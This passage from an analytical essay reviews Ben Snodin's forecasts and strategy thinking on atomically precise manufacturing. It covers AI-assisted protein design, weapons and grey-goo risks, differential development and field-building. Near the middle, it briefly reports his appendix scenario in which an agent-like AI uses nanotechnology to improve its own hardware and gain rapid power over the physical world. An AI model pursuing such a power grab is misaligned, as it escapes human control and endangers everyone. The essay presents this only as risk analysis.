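Snodin's guess about past progress implied that research would have to go more than 17 times as fast to reach APM by 2040. On the same budget, AI would need to do about 94% of the tasks perfectly under the stricter assumption, or about 76% under the moderate one. A bigger budget would reduce these shares. But the formula assumes that spending more on the remaining tasks speeds them up, which isn't true when each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.

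Improving AI on tasks it already does brings smaller gains. In Jones's model, if a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on AI and other machines, making those machines 10% more productive speeds up its research by only about 2%.

There are strong reasons to think experiments are the main constraint on the hard path, which builds stiff structures atom by atom. The commenter who put nanotechnology by 2040 below 1 in 10,000 objected that such structures are too unlike AI's training data, and someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company made the same case in more detail in an online debate. The most accurate practical methods for simulating chemical reactions take time that grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling that number makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Faster methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction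 works.

AI can often learn a shortcut for a slow calculation, but it needs reliable examples. For proteins, a public database holds hundreds of thousands of structures that researchers have determined by experiment. The company head pointed out that nothing similar exists for the reactions that would build diamond-like machines. AI might learn to imitate simulations that need little computing power perfectly and still be unable to tell where they are wrong. The company head accepted that AI could greatly speed up the design of larger rigid parts, whose behaviour is easier to simulate, but expected the first machines to take years of laboratory work, "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

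Others in the debate thought this underestimated what a much more intelligent AI could do. One replied that such an AI might notice patterns in existing data that people had missed, or find special cases in which the calculations are easy. Another imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company head answered that they would certainly fail, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

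The comparison goes too far. The scientists can't work out the number of fingers from what they know, whereas the laws that govern chemical reactions are well known and the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to apply them. That difficulty is real, and there are also practical problems that no simulation covers, such as the misshapen tips and rough surfaces that kept Philip Moriarty's team from succeeding with diamond. An AI might think of better ways to prepare tips and surfaces, but it would still have to try them out.

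Still, Snodin's 40% estimate gives an AI until 2040 to develop nanotechnology. The AI wouldn't have to do this by thought alone, because it could direct people or robots in as many laboratories as it could get. Ten years of laboratory work would finish in time if TAI came in 2028, but not if it came in 2036. Slow experiments are therefore a strong objection to the idea that nanotechnology would arrive within weeks of TAI, but a weaker one to Snodin's estimate, especially if TAI comes soon.

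### What AI protein design shows

The soft path looks better suited to AI because the available data are about proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a 19% success rate.

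The models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. They also redesigned parts of five medical antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions kept their ability to bind. In a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

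This counts against a broad claim that machine learning has little to offer molecular engineering. It also supports Snodin's expectation that AI short of TAI would help on the soft path, since any protein machine needs parts that fold into chosen shapes and bind to one another in chosen ways. But it is little evidence against the commenter's argument, which concerned structures unlike those in the training data. Better protein design is also consistent with the commenter's forecast, which allowed a small chance of big gains in making the things that living cells make.

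The results also fall well short of the first step on the soft path. A binding test shows that two proteins stick together, but not that a protein can hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right place, let go after the reaction and repeat this thousands of times. Even with such a protein, researchers would have to use its products to build stiffer machines, which would eventually be unlike the kinds of structure the AI had trained on.

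The 10.9% success rate also means that designers still depend on the laboratory. Suppose a machine needs ten new joints between proteins, and each design has a 10.9% chance of working. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about 2 in 10 billion. If researchers can test each joint separately, they need only about nine designs per joint on average, or some 90 tests in all. Rapid testing makes unreliable design useful, so on the soft path AI and experiments are likely to speed up progress most when they improve together.

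### Better computers and AI that can build

In the other direction, Snodin thought it very plausible that nanotechnology would make TAI arrive sooner by making computers cheaper and more powerful. He tentatively guessed that this would happen before nanotechnology had its main effects on weapons. Chipmakers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year making ever finer features, and he noted that this progression ends at or close to atomic precision. He also cited Paul Christiano's rough estimate that a top graphics chip does 10 to 100 times fewer operations per unit of power than a human brain, which suggests much better hardware is possible.

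Snodin speculated that abundant cheap computing could also affect what kind of TAI people build. It might make them more likely to stick with existing methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. He thought this could matter for safety but didn't say whether it would help or hurt. Nanotechnology might also let scientists monitor the brain in very fine detail, which could help them copy a whole brain in software or build AI that resembles one.

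Nanotechnology can speed up TAI only if it arrives first. By Snodin's 2022 estimates, it would do so in roughly 25–40% of the cases where nanotechnology arrives by 2040. With a 90% chance of TAI by 2040 and his other inputs unchanged, the share falls to about 1%. For anyone who expects TAI soon, the more relevant possibility is that TAI develops nanotechnology, which then provides the computers for even more powerful AI.

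Snodin mentioned in an appendix that an agent-like AI could use nanotechnology in this way to make better hardware and gain the ability to transform the physical world quickly. He listed this among effects that were perhaps less important than those in the main text. Laboratory delays matter more here than for his 2040 estimate, because an AI that needs ten years of experiments must rely on existing laboratories and factories throughout. One participant in the debate about simulation doubted that being able to design nanotechnology by thought alone mattered much, since weaker AI would probably have made people obsolete already.

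Once the first machinery worked, it could multiply very quickly. If it copied itself every three days, Snodin's threshold, one gram could become 1,000 tonnes after 30 doublings, or about 90 days, as long as there was enough material and energy.

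## What catastrophes did he fear, and should the technology be slowed, steered or studied?

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin worried that advanced nanotechnology might let ordinary people make weapons of mass destruction, or give states weapons more dangerous than any they have now. He thought it might also lead states to replace nuclear and biological weapons with safer ones, and he was very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall. He wanted people to study it before anyone tried to speed it up, but he didn't propose slowing it down.

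He guessed that if the technology arrived within 20 years and before TAI, there was a 70% chance that its effects, good or bad, would be at least as important as these. He thought so because he found it hard to imagine the technology not being a very big deal, though he added that he hadn't thought about it much and that his imagination might not be very good. Multiplying the 70% by his 1–2% chance that the technology arrives by 2040 and before TAI gives roughly a 0.7–1.4% chance of such effects from nanotechnology that arrives by then.

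### Weapons in many hands

Snodin borrowed two categories of danger from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball represents a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means in a world like ours, where police can't reliably stop small groups, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

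A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that these few people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The more damage a technology can do in one attack, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

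Snodin thought that nanotechnology could plausibly create this kind of danger if society failed to control it, because many people might then have devices that could make nuclear weapons, pathogens or something worse. Pathogens seem the greater worry because they are made of common elements and copy themselves. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a machine that assembles molecules can't turn one element into another. Such a machine might make enrichment equipment cheaper, but its owner would still need uranium.

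Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Civilisation could recover from that, so a Type-1 disaster need not be an existential catastrophe. Snodin allowed for this, saying that each effect might be an existential risk itself or might only raise the risk from other causes.

### States and grey goo

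In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise nuclear attack because neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's submarines. If some technology had made them easy to find, each side would have had a reason to strike first. Bostrom adds that automated manufacturing might make physical resources more valuable, which could make conquest profitable again.

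Snodin thought it very plausible that nanotechnology would allow weapons that posed a significantly higher existential risk than today's, and that some states would build them. He noted that the Soviet Union had worked on making smallpox deadlier and resistant to vaccines, even though it apparently couldn't protect its own people. But he acknowledged that a weapon that could kill everyone would presumably be less attractive, and that Soviet leaders might have expected to survive by isolating themselves.

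He also put "grey goo" in this category. In this scenario, self-replicating nanoscale machines turn the entire world into copies of themselves. Grey goo would have to find its own materials and power, whereas a nanofactory that builds another nanofactory depends on someone to supply them. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2015 that someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether they were possible at all.

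A commenter under Snodin's post argued that ecology gives reasons to doubt it. Living things are already self-replicating nanoscale machines, in millions of varieties, and none has come close to taking over the world. The commenter suggested several reasons:

- An organism that does well in one environment tends to do worse in others.
- When a population grows very large, its predators multiply too.
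- Organisms that eat others run out of food if their numbers explode, while those that live on sunlight can't move quickly.

The commenter accepted that designed machines might escape some of these limits, since evolution improves organisms only by small steps. Predators, for example, might be unable to digest a machine made of diamond-like material. The need for energy and raw materials would be harder to avoid. The ecological argument therefore makes a takeover of the whole planet look difficult, but it applies less to machines that attack only crops or human bodies. The commenter thought replicating inside people would be much easier, and counted such machines as biological weapons.

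The commenter also doubted that states would want grey goo, because a country that released it would probably destroy itself, and so couldn't credibly threaten to use it, unless it had secretly prepared a defence for itself. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) dismisses grey goo partly because few people want to destroy all life and those few are unlikely to have the skills. The commenter's argument is a more direct reply to Snodin, who was worried about states, which could have the skills and might build such a weapon without intending to use it.

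### Surveillance and safer weapons

In an appendix, Snodin described how states might use nanotechnology to build cheap drones, the size of insects or small mammals, that could watch and control the world's population without killing anyone. He thought this plausible and feared it could lead to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent because nobody can challenge it. But the same drones might stop people from using nanotechnology to make weapons at home. Bostrom thinks protecting the world from every Type-1 danger would require constant surveillance everywhere.

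Umbrello and Baum note a counterargument by the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers a worldwide dictatorship unlikely as long as enough other actors have the technology too. Wider access would make lock-in less likely, but it would also give more actors weapons.

Snodin thought it very plausible that nanotechnology would reduce the risk from existing weapons, because states might prefer new ones that were more useful and less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Umbrello and Baum argue that most states increasingly want precise weapons with small explosions, and that cost is one obstacle to replacing nuclear weapons with them. By making precision weapons cheaper, nanotechnology could help the United States and Russia to disarm, which would reduce the risk of a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. But states might use precise weapons more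 readily. Cheap ones could also threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, which would bring back the incentive to strike first.

### Is it good or bad on balance?

Umbrello and Baum tried to answer this by adding up APM's benefits and harms. They found benefits for wealth, the environment, nuclear disarmament and space travel. The main harms were violence by terrorists or rogue states, and faster computers that would leave people less time to make advanced AI safe. They couldn't tell whether the effects on surveillance would help or hurt. They tentatively concluded that APM would be beneficial overall, mainly because it could make solar power and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air much cheaper.

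This conclusion depends heavily on climate change, which they gave the most weight partly because it is well established and they considered the other risks more speculative. But an uncertain risk can still be very large, and they acknowledged that the answer could change if violence or AI turned out to matter more. Their case is also weaker if the technology arrives around 2110, Snodin's median date, because that would be too late to help with most of this century's emissions, though it could still remove carbon dioxide afterwards. Snodin put climate benefits in his appendix, among the effects that were perhaps less important.

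### The argument against speeding it up

Snodin gave three reasons not to speed up progress. The effects could be very good or very bad, a faster pace might be hard to reverse, and waiting might bring more information.

These reasons work only together. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Speeding it up now has an expected value of zero, so uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid doing so. But if people could wait, learn which it was and go ahead only if it was good, the expected value would be +50, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Waiting would gain much less if people could start now and easily stop after bad news, and nothing if they learned nothing in the meantime.

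The uncertainty about the effects seems real. Snodin considered many of the same effects as Umbrello and Baum but leaned a different way, and none of them could measure the most important ones.

Snodin argued that faster progress might be hard to reverse because it could attract interest, bringing in more researchers and keeping the pace up. This is plausible for a large push but less so for a small one. Drexler's ideas attracted a lot of attention and inspired a federal funding programme, yet research on APM remained small. The effect of a single grant might fade in the same way.

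Waiting brings information only if somebody looks for it, so Snodin's argument for waiting is also an argument for paying people to study the subject in the meantime. Umbrello and Baum describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still control a young technology but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to control. Some of the most useful facts, such as how reliable the machinery is, may come only from building it.

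A commenter from NanoLab, a group that wanted to develop APM quickly but with attention to the risks, objected that Snodin was ignoring the benefits and giving no value to saving billions of lives or preventing the collapse of civilisation. The commenter blamed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a moral priority. The accusation was unfair, since Snodin's appendix lists better medicine, greater wealth and a safer climate among the benefits, but he never estimated how much harm a delay would cause.

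Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many deaths the technology would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If the technology would prevent 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to roughly 600,000 deaths. A 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction would lead to as many deaths, on average, among the 8 billion people alive today. So even without counting future generations, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. If the technology would prevent half of all deaths, the delay has to reduce the risk by about 1 in 270. Counting future generations makes delay easier to justify, but only if it reduces the risk at all, and Snodin wasn't sure that it would.

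Snodin was open to changing his mind. He felt "a bit confused" about how harmful different kinds of acceleration would be, and thought people might one day correctly decide to speed the technology up.

### Could people steer it instead?

Differential technology development, an idea from Bostrom, means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his 2014 book, describes the principle as holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones.

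Snodin's 2022 post doesn't use the term, although he had used it in a report the year before. The post does list a similar idea among its possible interventions, which is to speed up particular areas of research "where that seems to promote safety", but it doesn't name any such areas. Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, applies the term to advice drawn largely from Snodin's work.

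Pathogen sensors are one candidate, because he listed biosensors among the products that might affect biological risk. Another is machinery designed so that it can't copy itself outside a factory. Both are inferences from his concerns, not proposals he made.

Steering APM itself would be hard because it is a general manufacturing technology. A factory that can make a wide range of sensors can probably make parts for weapons too, and Umbrello and Baum doubt that anyone could restrict APM to one use. Many of the early steps towards APM also have other uses. Better protein design, for example, would help people make vaccines as well as advance the soft path. It might be easier to develop defences with other technologies before nanotechnology arrives.

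Bostrom also applied the principle to the order in which technologies arrive. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that it would be better for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to come before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nanotechnology destroys civilisation and a 10% chance that superintelligence does. If nanotechnology comes first, civilisation has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 95% × 90% = 85.5%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 90%.

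The advantage disappears if getting superintelligence first means rushing it. If rushing raised its risk from 10% to 15%, the chance of survival would be 85%, slightly worse than with nanotechnology first. Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom's argument also assumes nanotechnology would be harmful without superintelligence to manage it, when they were trying to find out whether it would be. Snodin didn't say which should come first.

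### What makes a research field take off

Steering a technology requires some idea of what makes its field grow. In September 2021, Snodin and Megan Kinniment published a study of how fields that aim to build a technology become self-sustaining, or able to attract money and experts without relying on a few people or funders. The study covered ten fields, including AI, fusion power, RNA vaccines and APM. For each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a working prototype or funding that accepts a high risk of failure. They usually spent 10–20 hours collecting data on each field.

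Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took 5 years and lab-grown meat took 63. A field with fewer than 13 factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, while one with more than 20 had a good chance of doing so. Prototypes, practical designs, risk-tolerant funding and networks of researchers often appeared in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining. A famous advocate, international competition and wide public awareness were often absent.

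Snodin and Kinniment list APM as "Never Established" in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*. The only other unsuccessful field they cover was a programme to reverse ageing. Both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no prototypes, whereas none of the eight successful fields had either problem when they took off. Both had also received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so such funding doesn't seem to be enough to establish a field.

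DNA nanotechnology, Snodin's old field, did much better than APM. Ned Seeman worked on it for about 20 years before the tools were good enough to produce results that attracted other groups. Snodin dated the field's establishment to 2001, partly because several groups were active then and partly because of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. Public money for "nanotechnology" seems to have helped this field more than it helped APM.

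The study can't show what caused these fields to grow. It includes only eight successes, and the same person judged both the factors and the year each field took off. Snodin and Kinniment also knew of the two unsuccessful fields through communities that favour very ambitious ideas, which may be why both faced scientific opposition.

In 2022 Snodin warned that exciting public talk about nanotechnology, especially its military uses, could speed up its development. His earlier study suggests that public awareness isn't necessary for a field to take off, though it may help. If the pattern holds for APM, a convincing prototype would speed it up more than publicity alone, so people who want to avoid acceleration should be most careful about funding prototypes.

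A self-sustaining field may also be harder to steer. A reader of the 2021 report pointed out that companies might fund a field generously to influence its research, for example to avoid regulation. Such a field would count as self-sustaining but might do less good than a small one with well-meaning funders.

### Two or three people

Snodin proposed that two or three people each spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy research within three years, perhaps rising to the equivalent of four full-time researchers within five. He estimated that over the previous five years, the effective altruism community had devoted at most half of one person's time to it. For someone equally suited to several fields, he ranked this research a little below AI safety, AI governance and work on biological risks.

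He suggested three projects. Researchers could work out what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, and keep that plan in reserve. They could also forecast the technology's most important effects, or watch for signs of unexpectedly fast progress.

Some of this work could be dangerous. A detailed map of the technical routes would help researchers estimate when the technology might arrive, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build it. Keeping such results secret would make it harder to learn from the engineers who know most. Snodin suggested that funders could ask researchers to get approval from trusted people before sharing work widely. He also warned about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic may take it even if the rest think it unwise.

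He expected years of visible development before the technology arrived, which was the strongest reason to put off the research. But some of the research has to happen in sequence, because newcomers need time to learn the subject and later work depends on clear concepts. He concluded that a few people should lay the foundations and be ready to expand the effort if progress sped up.

His case also assumed that planning for a world after TAI would be of little use, because TAI would change too much. He wasn't confident about this, and noted that if he was wrong, the case for the research would be stronger. The assumption matters most for people who expect TAI soon. Some preparations might still be useful after TAI, such as rules about who may own the machinery, but Snodin didn't develop any.

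He expected to spend about a quarter of his own time on the subject over the following year, with perhaps a 50% chance of spending very little. Snodin repeated the staffing proposal in November 2022, when he announced his database of articles. His team at Rethink Priorities turned to AI projects in 2023. In January 2024, Wen wrote that very few people were working on nanotechnology strategy and suggested that it might be better to focus on making transformative AI safe.
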